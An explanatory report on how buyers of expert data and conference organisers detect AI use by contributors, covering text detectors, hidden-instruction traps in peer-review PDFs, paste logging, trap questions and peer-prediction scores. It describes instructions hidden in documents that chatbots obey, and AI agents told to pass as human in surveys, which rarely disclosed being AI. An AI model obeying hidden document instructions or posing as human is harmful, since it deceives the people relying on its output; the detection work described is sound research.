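An expert can also take a model's ideas and put them in their own words. Desai and colleagues tested whether AI models could attribute the ideas in stories that people had written from a model's ideas. Claude Fable 5.2 did so correctly in 98% of cases, but the other five leading commercial models did so in only 30% to 80%. This kind of test would be very useful for rubrics, because the buyer pays for the criteria and the wording hardly matters. But it could also lead buyers to wrongly accuse experts of using AI, because an accountant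 and a model will list many of the same criteria when both draw on the tax code.

Showing contributors' text to such a model can reveal who wrote it. Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 anonymous conference reviews from 2020 that had never been public. It did best with people who had published a lot, as many experts have. A vendor that promises anonymity therefore needs to do more than remove names.

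### Short text

A physician who compares two answers may write only a sentence or two to explain the choice. Many detectors average a score over tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model reads, and an average over a few tokens varies more than an average over many. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, worked out what this does to a threshold that someone has set on longer text. If the average score of human writing is the same at every length, then

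false positive rate at n tokens = 1 − Φ(z × √(n / n₀))

where n₀ is the length for which the threshold was right, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and z depends on the false positive rate at that length (2.33 for a rate of 1%). A threshold that wrongly flags 1% of human texts at 200 tokens will flag 12% at 50 tokens and 30% at ten.

Janga and Zhan then tested three open-source detectors on real text. Binoculars behaved much as the formula predicts. With a threshold meant to give 5% false positives, it flagged 29% of ten-token human passages. The other two flagged under 2% of these passages because their scores for human writing fell as the text got shorter, but they also missed nearly all the AI text. With a separate threshold for each length, false positives averaged 5%, and the best detector caught 59% of AI passages at 200 tokens and 11% at ten.

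Commercial detectors do better, but they also need a minimum length of text. Chicago Booth reports that three commercial detectors kept false positives below 1% in a University of Chicago audit. Even on short passages, GPTZero gave the AI text a higher score than the human text in 96% of random pairs. Pangram returns no result for texts under 50 words, and The Decoder reports that Originality.ai often returned none at that length.

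A buyer can give a detector more text to work with by joining a contributor's comments together. Janga and Zhan estimate that one of their detectors would need about 1,100 tokens to catch 80% of AI text while wrongly flagging 5% of human text. If each comment has 40 tokens, that is 28 comments. Combining comments can help find someone who copies everything from a chatbot, but someone who consults one on one comparison in ten would barely change the average.

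### Non-native and edited writing

Many expert contributors write in a second language. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 open-source detectors on manuscripts by non-native speakers of English, before and after professional editing. The full set had 135,389 before-and-after pairs. On the pairs from before 2023, when practically nobody could have used ChatGPT, false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Binoculars flagged almost none of these texts, while four simpler detectors flagged almost all of them.

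Human editing also raised one detector's false positive rate from 25% to 32% and lowered another's from 17% to 8%. Park and colleagues used each detector's standard settings and tested no commercial detectors, so the worst figures are weak evidence of how Pangram or GPTZero perform. Text length may also matter. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) cites a report by Turnitin, which sells a detector, that its tool wrongly flagged non-native writers significantly more often than native writers only in texts of under 300 words.

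AI editing is harder to deal with, because a buyer may have allowed it. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, started with 3,499 peer reviews that academics wrote before chatbots existed. They had several models write new reviews of the same papers and polish the human reviews without changing the content. The table combines their results with Epoch AI's and counts only texts that a detector labelled "AI", not those it labelled "mixed".

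| Text | Pangram | GPTZero | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages of about 500 words | 0% | 0% | Epoch AI |
| AI passages from a short prompt | 100% | 99% | Epoch AI |
| AI scientific passages in an author's style | 75% | 76% | Epoch AI |
| Human peer reviews | 0% | 1% | Saha and colleagues |
| AI peer reviews | 98.3% | 95.8% | Saha and colleagues |
| Human peer reviews polished by AI | 3.1% | 3.4% | Saha and colleagues |

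If 1,000 physicians each used AI to polish a comment, with permission, either detector would label more than 30 comments as AI-written. Grammarly-style corrections did not cause similar errors, but translation with a language model did, so the cardiologist who thinks in Portuguese would be at risk of being wrongly flagged.

Counting "mixed" labels as AI use catches more people but produces more false accusations. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested both detectors on essays written before ChatGPT. GPTZero's false positive rate was very low when only confident "AI" labels counted as AI use, but rose about tenfold when "mixed" and less confident labels counted too.

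On real text of unknown origin, the two best-known detectors disagree more than these error rates suggest. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that GPTZero labelled as human 108 of 500 newspaper articles that Pangram had labelled as AI-written. One detector was wrong about each of those 108 articles, but nobody knows how often it was GPTZero and how often it was Pangram. Both companies have updated their detectors since.

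### How a hidden instruction works

Hidden-instruction tests don't depend on writing style. *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) presents one to detect academic reviewers who upload a paper to a chatbot and submit the review it writes.

The conference organisers make a long list of phrases. In the most successful version, these were 109,989 invented citations, such as "Baker et al. (2019)", made by combining 9,999 surnames with 11 years. For each paper, a computer picks one citation at random, and the organisers add an instruction to the PDF to begin the review with it. The text is hidden from human readers, for example by making it white on a white background, but a chatbot that reads the file will usually follow the instruction. When the review comes back, a program searches it for that paper's citation.

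The models that Rao and colleagues tested in 2025 included the citation in 98.6% of their reviews on average. When another model paraphrased the reviews, the citation remained in at least 94% of them.

An honest reviewer could still use one of the phrases by coincidence, and a large conference has tens of thousands of reviews. Suppose the list has W phrases and a program finds m matches in the whole set of reviews, counting every phrase from the list in every review. If people wrote all the reviews, each match has only a 1 in W chance of being the phrase that the computer picked for that paper. The chance of even one false accusation in the whole set is therefore at most

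m / W

In 10,022 reviews from 2021, before ChatGPT, Rao and colleagues found about 0.032 matches per review, or roughly 320 in total. The organisers could have checked every review with at most a 0.3% chance of falsely accusing anyone (320 matches / 109,989 possible phrases). If the total is too large, they set aside the reviews and phrases with the most matches before looking at which phrases the computer picked. This limit holds however people write, even if someone sounds like a chatbot, because the computer picks the phrases at random.

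The Bonferroni correction, the usual way to handle many tests, divides the acceptable risk equally among them. For a 5% risk over 10,022 reviews, each review could have a risk of only about 1 in 200,000. A single match carries a risk of 1 in 109,989, which is above that limit, so the organisers could never flag anyone. The new method avoids this because most reviews contain no match and use none of the acceptable risk.

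The test flagged none of the 10,022 reviews, nor any of another 28,028 from 2024 that had no hidden instructions. The choice of phrases matters a lot. When the researchers used 1,000 rare technical terms instead of citations, the average review already contained more than four of them. The test then discarded so much that it caught at most 4% of AI reviews.

### What ICML found in 2026

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) used a version of this test in 2026. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) describes the organisers' surveys of past reviewers. In one survey, about 40% of the 74 respondents strongly preferred a complete ban on AI, and about 30% strongly preferred a policy that allowed some use. ICML therefore offered both a ban, Policy A, and a more permissive Policy B, which let reviewers use AI to understand a paper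 and to polish reviews they had written. No reviewer who strongly preferred Policy B had to follow Policy A.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of hiding instructions in papers sent for review. The organisers made a list of 170,000 phrases, picked two at random for each paper, and hid an instruction in the PDF telling an LLM to include both phrases in its review. The chance of picking any particular pair is less than one in ten billion. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time.

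ICML acted only against reviewers under Policy A, who had agreed not to use AI. It detected AI use in 795 reviews by 506 of them. A person checked each case, partly to make sure the reviewer wasn't just pointing out the hidden text. ICML deleted the 795 reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used AI for more than half of their reviews, along with all their other reviews. Every paper had to have an author nominated as a reviewer, and ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because that reviewer had broken the ban.

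Agarwal and colleagues report that the 795 detected reviews were about 1% of all reviews, including those by reviewers who were allowed to use AI. The rate under Policy A, which banned AI use, was therefore higher. It would be about 2% if half of all reviews came under Policy A, and about 4% if a quarter did. Models sometimes ignored the hidden instruction. If they followed it 80% of the time, the 795 detected reviews would imply nearly 1,000 by reviewers who had relied on a model in the same way. The test also missed people who revised the model's text or noticed the instruction, and the method was public for almost the whole review period. Agarwal and colleagues think the test may have caught only some of the most careless users.

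Hundreds of these reviewers broke the ban even though they had accepted it and had their own papers at stake. Paid experts may behave differently, but a buyer shouldn't assume that a signed promise is enough to prevent AI use.

### Objections to covert tests

NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, also hid instructions in its papers in 2026, and several reviewers noticed. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer saw the hidden text after converting a paper to a Word document, as he sometimes does. He thought the paper's authors had planted it to manipulate AI reviewers, and at first rejected the paper. He withdrew the rejection after finding hidden text in a second paper and reading about the practice online. He worries that other reviewers have rejected papers for the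 same reason.

Auer objects more broadly that a trap that presumes bad faith "corrodes the relationship the whole system depends on." Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same instruction in all four papers she reviewed. She thinks such tests put too much blame on reviewers and leave the larger problems of peer review unsolved.

The NeurIPS organisers said they were telling reviewers who noticed the text not to penalise the papers. They also said that discussing the method in detail would make it less effective. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML test and helped develop the method, told The Transmitter that researchers there had shown "overwhelming support" because they were tired of colleagues pasting in AI reviews.

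Innocent authors could have lost a publication because of Auer's mistake, so organisers should at least tell reviewers that hidden text may come from the conference. His point about trust seems weaker where people have agreed to a ban and know that someone will check. A buyer could state in the contract that some tasks contain hidden tests, without saying which ones. The warning might mean that fewer people are caught, but it might also persuade some people not to use AI.

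The guarantee against false accusations also depends on picking the phrases at random. The Transmitter gives "The claims of the paper" as one of the NeurIPS phrases, which an honest reviewer could easily write. If the organisers used the same few phrases in every paper, the m / W limit would not apply.

A buyer of expert data could hide instructions in a client's question or in the AI models' answers that contributors compare. The test needs written output, so it could work when contributors write a rubric or explain a choice, but not when they only choose between A and B. It doesn't suit tasks where contributors are allowed to consult a model, such as writing hard test questions. The buyer must also remove the instructions before training on the material, and a screen reader might read them aloud to a blind contributor. The detection rate may fall because developers treat instructions hidden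 in documents as a security problem and train models to ignore them.

### Copying, pasting and keystrokes

A web page can record when someone copies, pastes, types or switches to another window. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) recorded all these actions for 250 people who took a survey about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025.

Copying and pasting were the most useful signs of AI use. Nearly a third of participants did one or the other at least once, so a single event is weak evidence of AI use. The researchers therefore flagged participants who copied text from the survey and also pasted at least ten words from elsewhere, who pasted something for every open question, or who said they had used AI. One participant pasted the words "Ask ChatGPT", which appear on a button in ChatGPT, and deleted them before submitting.

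In the basic five-minute survey, this rule flagged 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 84% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. The 8% is four people, so the true share could be from about 2% to 19%. On Mechanical Turk, 41% of participants had closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some were working together. The 84% may therefore reflect organised fraud more than ordinary workers asking a chatbot for help.

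Xu and Malkin couldn't establish who had used AI, so their rule has no measured detection rate or false positive rate. Two people who read the answers formed their own suspicions, and the rule flagged 80% of the people they suspected, which gives it some indirect support. In the study of medical summaries on Prolific, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, a text detector classified 55% of summaries as AI-written when the worker had copied text and 9% when the worker had not.

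The people whom Xu and Malkin flagged took a median of 607 seconds, compared with 372 for everyone else, so a minimum time limit would not have caught them. The difference in times could be due to chance.

Such a rule would probably flag more honest people on expert tasks, because a lawyer may write a long analysis in Word and paste it in, or paste a passage from a statute. The buyer could ask everyone to write in its own editor, which can save the draft as it grows. People usually delete sentences and move paragraphs as they develop an argument, but they have less reason to when retyping a finished answer. Xu and Malkin suggest comparing typing rhythms and counting deletions, but they found nothing suspicious when they looked at keystroke timing themselves. Nobody seems to have measured how well such methods work on specialists.

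### Asking for honesty and blocking the clipboard

Xu and Malkin also tried to prevent AI use by asking 50 people on Prolific to agree not to use it. The rule flagged none of them, compared with four people in the group that wasn't asked. The groups were too small to show that the request caused the difference.

On Mechanical Turk they disabled copying and pasting for 51 people. They estimate that at least 27.5% still used AI, which is much less than 84%, but blocking the clipboard also removed the main evidence of AI use. The data didn't improve. About 29% of people gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about handling data, and another 14% or so sent no keystroke data, which suggests that they had interfered with the page. People unwilling to do the work properly found another way to avoid it. Blocking might work better with conscientious experts, but it would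 also inconvenience them.

*Prevalence and prevention* had tested both measures in 2023 with more people. Its text detector put AI use at 27.6% with neither measure, about 24% with only a direct request or only blocked copying and pasting, and 15.8% with both. The request also reduced the share of essential keywords in the summaries by 6.2%, even among those that the detector rated as human. Some of this reduction may be because AI summaries contained more keywords and the request reduced the number of AI summaries that the detector missed.

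Asking people afterwards whether they used AI is easy but misses most of those who did. In the same trial, 31 workers left strong evidence of AI use, such as finishing impossibly fast or pasting in parts of ChatGPT's web page, but only 11 of them admitted it.

### Screenshots and screen recordings

Some platforms screenshot contributors' screens, as Outlier did with Hubstaff. No vendor seems to have published how often this catches AI use, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose a program takes screenshots at random moments, one every ten minutes on average, and a contributor has a chatbot on the screen for one minute per task. The chance that at least one screenshot shows the chatbot is just under 10% for one task and about 86% over 20 tasks. Screenshots are much better at detecting heavy users than a single question to a chatbot, and they don't capture chatbot use on a phone.

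Someone also has to review the screenshots. A rubric that takes three hours to write would produce about 18, so an order for 2,000 rubrics would produce about 36,000. A model could sort them, but they may show a physician's patient records, a lawyer's client files or private messages. A continuous recording would miss less of the expert's work but capture even more of this private information.

Xu and Malkin consider screen recording a last resort because it invades privacy and people can still get around it. They suggest that platforms instead offer a locked-down browser, like those some universities use for exams, which prevents people from opening other programs. The browser keeps private files out of the record, but it blocks the reference works that experts need unless the buyer supplies them. A buyer could require it for an answer key but not for ordinary comparisons.

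### AI agents that do the whole task

A contributor could also give the whole task to an AI agent that reads the page, clicks and types. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) told nine agents to pass as human and ignore hidden commands, then had each agent complete a survey 40 times. They compared these 360 runs with answers from 3,242 people on Prolific.

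No single check caught all the agents. Cloudflare, which filters automated traffic, stopped none of them. A checkbox that people cannot see caught one agent in 3% of its runs and another in all of them. Google's reCAPTCHA, which scores how automated a visitor looks, flagged every run of two agents and 60% of a third agent's runs. A log of attempts to paste caught every run of two agents. A hidden instruction to mention mango ice cream caught every run of the five agents that read the page's code instead of looking at the screen, but no runs of the other four.

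Together, reCAPTCHA, the paste log and the ice-cream instruction would have caught all 360 runs. This is known only in hindsight, and a new agent might pass all three checks. Rilla and colleagues don't report how often people failed these checks, so the false positive rates are unknown, though people certainly paste sometimes.

The researchers conclude that written answers separated agents from people best. On average, the agents' texts differed from people's much more than their response times or ratings did. But the researchers measured text on 1,024 scales and combined the differences into one distance, whereas they measured response time on only one scale. A difference of half a standard deviation on each of the 1,024 scales gives a distance of 16, about what they found for the most human-like group of agents. Written answers may still be the best sign of AI use, but this comparison exaggerates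 their advantage. A distance between averages also doesn't show how many individual respondents a buyer would misclassify.

Asking for no AI can work on some agents. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin ran three commercial agents 270 times. When the survey asked for answers without AI help, Claude's agent completed none of its 30 runs and Perplexity's completed seven, compared with 17 and 21 on the basic survey. Gemini's agent never completed any version. Perplexity's agent disclosed that it was an AI in 27 of the 28 surveys it finished. The agents that Rilla and colleagues had told to pass as human rarely disclosed this, so asking is much less useful against someone who is trying to deceive. A tax rubric with 30 criteria contains far more text than a survey answer, so a buyer of expert work at least has more text to run through a detector.

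## Detecting copied ratings and collusion

Text detectors don't work when a contributor submits only a rating or a choice between two answers. About half of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found on Prolific included a response of this kind. A copied "A" looks the same as an honest "A", so a buyer has to examine many responses together. The buyer can check whether a contributor repeats a model's mistakes, and whether contributors agree with one another for reasons other than honest judgment, such as collusion.

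### Sharing answers, accounts or a chatbot

Two accountants who work on the same tasks can send each other their answers. *The detection of cheating in multiple choice examinations* (2015) compares honest exam candidates to coins tossed separately, and candidates who communicate to coins with a hidden connection. Two good candidates will often agree because both are usually right, so frequent agreement proves little. Agreement becomes suspicious when it is more frequent than their individual accuracy would produce, especially on wrong answers that few other people give.

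One person may also work through several accounts, some of them rented. The accounts' answers will share quirks, such as frequent bullet points, but they won't match perfectly because people don't always repeat their own choices. The best evidence is often outside the answers, such as accounts that share a device or an internet address, or that are never active at the same time.

When strangers paste their tasks into the same chatbot, their answers match even though an investigator would find no connection between them. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed researchers who collect data from online workers. Of the 44 who had seen AI-generated responses to free-text tasks, 14 said that one sign was high similarity between different workers' responses. Similar sentences are easy to notice, but similar ratings are harder to interpret because honest people often give them too.

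| Who agrees | Whose errors they share | Evidence outside the answers |
|---|---|---|
| People who share answers | Those of whoever supplied the answers | Messages, similar timing |
| One person with several accounts | That person's own | Shared devices or addresses, hours that never overlap |
| Strangers who copy the same model | The model's | Usually none that connects them |

These patterns can overlap. For example, someone with five accounts can paste every task into a chatbot, and a group can share a chatbot's answers instead of its own.

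### How copiers come to look like the best workers

Suppose contributors answer the same questions, each with two equally likely answers. Some are honest experts, who are right 90% of the time, and others copy their answers from a chatbot that is right 80% of the time. The experts' errors are independent of each other and of the chatbot's. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of questions. An expert and a copier agree on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%. Two copiers agree on every question, although they are right less often than the experts.

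A check for agreement works if only one contributor copies, because the copier agrees with colleagues 74% of the time while the others average 81%. With three copiers, the copiers average 79.8% and the honest experts 79.3%, so a vendor that removes those who agree least would start to remove honest experts. With five, the copiers average 86% and the honest experts 78%.

Nobody has to plan this, yet a bonus for agreement would pay these copiers more than the experts.

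### Gold questions that the model gets wrong

Copying from a strong model helps contributors pass ordinary gold questions, but the buyer can detect it with questions to which a popular model reliably gives the same wrong answer and honest experts seldom give that answer. To find such questions, the buyer can take a large set with trusted answers, ask the model each one many times, and keep those on which it repeats an error. A few experts can then answer these under supervision to check that they seldom make the same error.

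Suppose a copier repeats the model's error 80% of the time and an honest expert makes it 10% of the time. Each repeat is then eight times as likely from a copier as from an honest expert. If the questions are independent, five repeats in a row favour copying by

8 × 8 × 8 × 8 × 8 = 8⁵, or about 33,000 to 1

Each question on which the contributor avoids the error multiplies the likelihood ratio for copying by 0.2 / 0.9. Three repeated errors out of five therefore favour copying by only 8³ × (0.2 / 0.9)², or about 25 to 1.

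The odds that a contributor is copying depend on both these ratios and how common copying is. If one contributor in 100 copies everything, the odds of copying are 1 to 99 before the test. Five repeats raise them to about 330 to 1. Three repeats out of five raise them only to about 1 to 4, so the contributor is still probably honest.

The questions also have to be independent. If all five depend on the same tax rule, an accountant who misunderstands it will make all five errors, so together they are little stronger evidence of copying than a single error, which favours copying by 8 to 1. The result also depends heavily on the estimate of how often honest experts make each error. If they make it 20% of the time instead of 10%, five repeated errors favour copying by 4⁵, or about 1,000 to 1.

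Comparisons need a slightly different test because, as Liu and colleagues point out, people may legitimately prefer different answers and there is usually no true label. The buyer can instead use pairs on which supervised experts nearly all choose one answer and the model reliably chooses the other. Unusual taste may explain why a physician makes the model's choice on one such pair, but it is a much less plausible explanation for doing so on nine out of ten.

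### Finding or creating such questions

People and chatbots find different questions hard. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, by Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, compared 931 high-school students with six chatbots, each run 20 times, on 22 chemistry questions. On one question, 66% of the students but only 24% of the chatbot runs were correct. On another, 92% of the students and all of the chatbot runs were correct.

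Their method looks for questions that are harder for chatbots than for people with similar scores on the rest of the test. As a check, they replaced the chatbots' answers with those of randomly chosen students 50 times. The more reliable of their two statistical methods then flagged few questions, apart from some that were poor measures of chemistry knowledge. Subject experts found that chatbots struggled with incomplete diagrams, subtle wording and long calculations.

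A good trap needs a consistent wrong answer as well as a low score, because a model that picks a different wrong answer each time leaves no pattern. The traps also go out of date. Half of the chatbots were older versions, and the newer ones did much better.

An earlier approach looks at the whole pattern of right and wrong answers. *Identifying Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Use on Multiple-Choice, General Chemistry Exams* (Sorenson and Hanson, 2024) used Rasch analysis, which estimates each question's difficulty and each person's ability, to find people whose answers don't fit those estimates. ChatGPT sometimes got easy questions wrong and hard ones right. Florida State University reported that these differences identified ChatGPT with almost 100% accuracy. A current model that answers nearly every question correctly would show much less of this pattern.

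A buyer can also create the errors. Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, subtly changed the images in multiple-choice questions to steer chatbots towards a randomly chosen wrong answer. The images still meant the same thing to people. On questions that a chatbot had originally answered correctly, the changes produced the chosen error only 2% to 8% of the time on average, depending on the question set. But a change that worked once usually kept working, so the researchers could select enough questions for a 20-question test.

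They designed the test to catch copying from Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. They calculated that it would catch at least 95% of students who copied from one of these models throughout and would wrongly flag fewer than 8 in 10,000 honest students. The false positive rate is based on five researchers' estimates of how often a student would choose each planted answer by mistake. Assuming a 50% chance for every question raised it to about 2%.

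The test also worked well for Gemini 3 Flash, which wasn't used to choose the questions. It failed for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Nano. To catch 95% of students who copied from either, a teacher would have to wrongly flag about 26% of honest students. A buyer of expert data could face the same problem with any model it hadn't planned for. Physicians who compare descriptions of an X-ray could take such a test, but the method doesn't suit the many comparisons that contain only text.

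### Correlated agreement

Trap questions use up paid time, and contributors may warn one another about them. Peer prediction, a family of scoring rules, avoids both problems by scoring the ordinary work. It rewards contributors for informative agreement with one another when no correct answer is known.

Simple agreement is a poor score because people can agree without looking at the task. If only 5% of a set of comments are toxic, two people who label everything "not toxic" will agree every time. The correlated agreement score corrects for this by asking whether two people agree more when they are answering the same question:

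score = agreement on the same question − agreement on different questions

Two people who always write "not toxic" score zero because their answers to different questions, such as one person's answer to question 12 and the other's to question 40, match as often as their answers to the same question. On a scale with more than two options, the method also counts two different ratings as agreement if they occur together on the same question more often than chance would predict.

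In the example with two equally likely answers, any two contributors' answers to different questions match half the time. Two honest experts therefore score 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32, while two copiers score 1.00 − 0.50 = 0.50. The subtraction catches people who give the same answer to every question. It misses the copiers because their answers vary with the question, so agreement that comes from the chatbot is counted as shared knowledge.

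### Allowing for what the model would have answered

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) extends the score to deal with this. The buyer first has its own model answer the questions, then groups the questions by the model's answer and makes the same subtraction within each group, which is called conditioning on the model's answer. The final score is the average across groups, weighted by the number of questions in each.

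Take the questions to which the buyer's model answered A. It is right on 80% of them, so an honest expert answers A on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%, of them. Two honest experts still agree on the same question 82% of the time. On different questions from this group, they agree 0.74² + 0.26², or 61.5%, of the time. Their score is therefore

0.82 − 0.615 = 0.205

Two people who copied from this model answered A to every question in the group. Their answers match whether the buyer compares them on the same question or on different ones, so their score is 1 − 1, or zero. A copier paired with an honest expert also scores zero, because the expert has the same 74% chance of answering A in both comparisons. The honest experts still score above zero with each other because they tend to disagree with the model on the same questions, the ones it got wrong.

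The next table applies both scores to the project with ten contributors. Each figure is a contributor's average score with the other nine.

| Copiers among ten | Plain score, honest expert | Plain score, copier | Conditioned score, honest expert | Conditioned score, copier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | – | 0.20 | – |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0 |
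| 8 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.02 | 0 |

Conditioning keeps the copiers' scores at zero however many there are, but honest experts score lower as more experts copy. With eight copiers, the two honest experts score so close to zero that chance could easily hide the difference between them and the copiers.

Better models cause the same difficulty. If the chatbot were right 95% of the time and the experts still 90%, two honest experts would have a conditioned score of only 0.06. If the chatbot were right 99% of the time, the score would be 0.01. The experts' answers would share almost no information that the buyer's model didn't already supply. The method therefore works better for questions on which people share a judgement that models lack, such as what a frightened patient needs to hear, than for questions with a fact to look up.

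### The assumptions, and which ones failed

The example assumes that the buyer's model and the copiers' chatbot give identical answers, but even the same model can answer a question differently when asked twice. Zhang and colleagues prove that their score favours honesty over any other strategy, up to a small error, if two conditions approximately hold. Once the buyer knows its own model's answer, a copied answer must give no further information about the truth, and two copied answers must give no further information about each other.

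The researchers tested these conditions with five models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and small versions of Gemma, Mistral and Phi. One dataset had 3,459 social media comments that Mechanical Turk workers had labelled as hateful, offensive or toxic. The other had 10,461 comparisons of AI answers, each rated by two ordinary workers and two experts from Prolific.

Neither condition held. Even when the buyer and the copiers used the same model, the copied answers were still related to people's answers and to one another. When the buyer and the copiers used different models, the copied answers were often much more strongly related to people's answers.

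A weaker assumption is enough if contributors either judge a question honestly or copy, but don't combine the two. After conditioning on the AI's answers, two honest people's answers must be more closely related than a copier's answers are to an honest person's or another copier's. This generally held when the buyer conditioned on answers from the model the copiers had used. For example, before conditioning, GPT-4's ratings in the comparison dataset were more closely related to people's ratings than two experts' ratings were to each other. Conditioning on a separate set of GPT-4 answers reversed this.

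The one exception was a pair of GPT-4 copiers in the same comparison dataset, whose ratings remained slightly more closely related than those of two people (0.26 against 0.23). A project in which most contributors copied GPT-4 could therefore still have rewarded them for copying.

The method makes other assumptions that expert work may not satisfy. It treats the questions as similar and independent, and it estimates what counts as agreement as if all contributors behaved alike. It also assumes that an expert's answer and a model's answer are related only through the truth, which is false if both prefer longer answers for no good reason.

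### Results with simulated copiers

Zhang and colleagues replaced some of the people in these datasets with simulated cheaters. Up to 20% of the contributors copied a model on every question, up to 20% answered at random, and up to 20% usually gave the most common label. The researchers then measured how well each method separated the original people from the cheaters. The results below are for cheaters that copied GPT-4. A value of 0.85 means that a randomly chosen person scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater 85% of the time, and 0.50 is no better than guessing.

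| Labels | Simple agreement | Correlated agreement | Estimated error rates | Agreement against the model | Conditioned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Offensive | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxic | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Better of two AI answers | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

"Estimated error rates" refers to an older method that estimates the correct answers using each person's estimated reliability, then re-estimates each person's reliability using those answers, and repeats. "Agreement against the model" counts only cases where two people agree on an answer that differs from the model's.

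The conditioned score was only slightly better than plain correlated agreement on the toxicity labels, but much better on comparisons, which matter most to a buyer training a reward model. In the worst tenth of the simulated mixtures for comparisons, the conditioned score fell to 0.77, while the other methods fell to 0.45 or below, so they tended to rank cheaters above honest people.

The conditioned score wasn't always best. When the copiers used GPT-3.5 or Phi on comparisons, it reached 0.91 and 0.93, while the older method of estimating error rates reached 0.96 and 0.97. These weaker models' answers probably differed enough from people's to stand out without conditioning.

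The buyer needs model answers to only some of the questions. In nearly all the tests, answers to half the questions were enough for the conditioned score to beat plain correlated agreement, and in some cases a fifth was enough.

Even an AUC of 0.85 is too low to justify accusing anyone. If honest people's and cheaters' scores followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of honest people would catch about 43% of cheaters, and one that wrongly flagged 1% would catch about 20%. The true detection rates may be somewhat better, because some of the people labeled honest in the datasets may have been cheating. A buyer could still use the score to decide whose work to examine first.

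### People who copy only some answers

The simulated copiers took every answer from a model, but real contributors may do most of the work themselves and ask a chatbot when they are tired. If an expert in the worked example copies a random 20% of the answers, the conditioned score with honest colleagues falls by 20%, from 0.205 to about 0.164. People in Zhang and colleagues' comparison dataset answered roughly 180 questions each on average. With that many questions and one comparison per question, chance alone typically moves an honest expert's score by about 0.04, so the drop would be hard to see. It would take about 700 questions to reduce the chance variation to half the size of the drop.

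Trap questions also miss many people who copy only some of the time. Suppose the buyer uses ten trap questions and flags anyone who repeats the model's error on at least five. This catches more than 99% of people who copy everything and wrongly flags about 0.2% of honest experts. Someone who copies half the time has a 45% chance of repeating each error, so the buyer catches only about half of these people.

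An expert who asks the chatbot only about difficult questions is harder still to catch, because they will answer a trap that looks easy without help. The weaker condition also doesn't cover people who combine their judgement with the model's, such as someone who labels a comment toxic if either they or the model think it is. Zhang and colleagues construct a case where two people who combine answers this way score higher than they would by reporting honestly. They conclude that catching such strategies may require checking many answers against the truth.

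A buyer can collect more evidence by tracking contributors across projects. Sehgal and colleagues recommend combining quality signals about each worker across studies because a few heavy users account for most of the AI assistance.

### When the copiers use another model

A buyer seldom knows which chatbot its contributors are using, and conditioning on the wrong model barely reduces the reward for copying. Suppose the copiers in the worked example use a second model that is also right 80% of the time but makes unrelated errors. When the buyer's model answers A, the second model also answers A 68% of the time. Two people who copy from the second model therefore have a conditioned score of 1 − (0.68² + 0.32²), or about 0.44, more than twice the honest experts' 0.205.

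Zhang and colleagues solve this by calculating a separate score for each model that contributors might plausibly use and keeping the lowest. An honest expert scores reasonably well whichever model the buyer conditions on, while a copier scores badly on at least one. In simulations where each copier chose at random between two models, this was the most consistent of the methods they tried. The list must still include the models that copiers use, and each added model increases the chance that an honest expert gets a low score through bad luck.

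Copiers should worry the buyer less if each uses a different model. In the worked example, the only person copying from the second model scores about 0.15 with honest colleagues, below the experts' 0.205. Older methods can also identify such people as outliers. The danger arises when many contributors use the same model and the buyer has left it out.

### Groups that coordinate

People who share answers can defeat the conditioned score without using AI. Suppose one expert does the work honestly and two friends copy it. The three agree on every question, but the buyer's model predicts their answers no better than it predicts any honest expert's. Each pair scores 1 − 0.615, or 0.385, nearly twice what independent experts get. The buyer can't condition on the shared answers because it doesn't know which expert supplied them.

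Random assignment makes collusion harder in large projects. If a vendor gives each task to three people chosen at random from 200, a member of a group of five will share about 4% of their tasks with another member. With ten contributors, they will share 72%, and projects for rare specialists may be that small. Random assignment also doesn't prevent strangers from giving matching ratings because they copied the same model.

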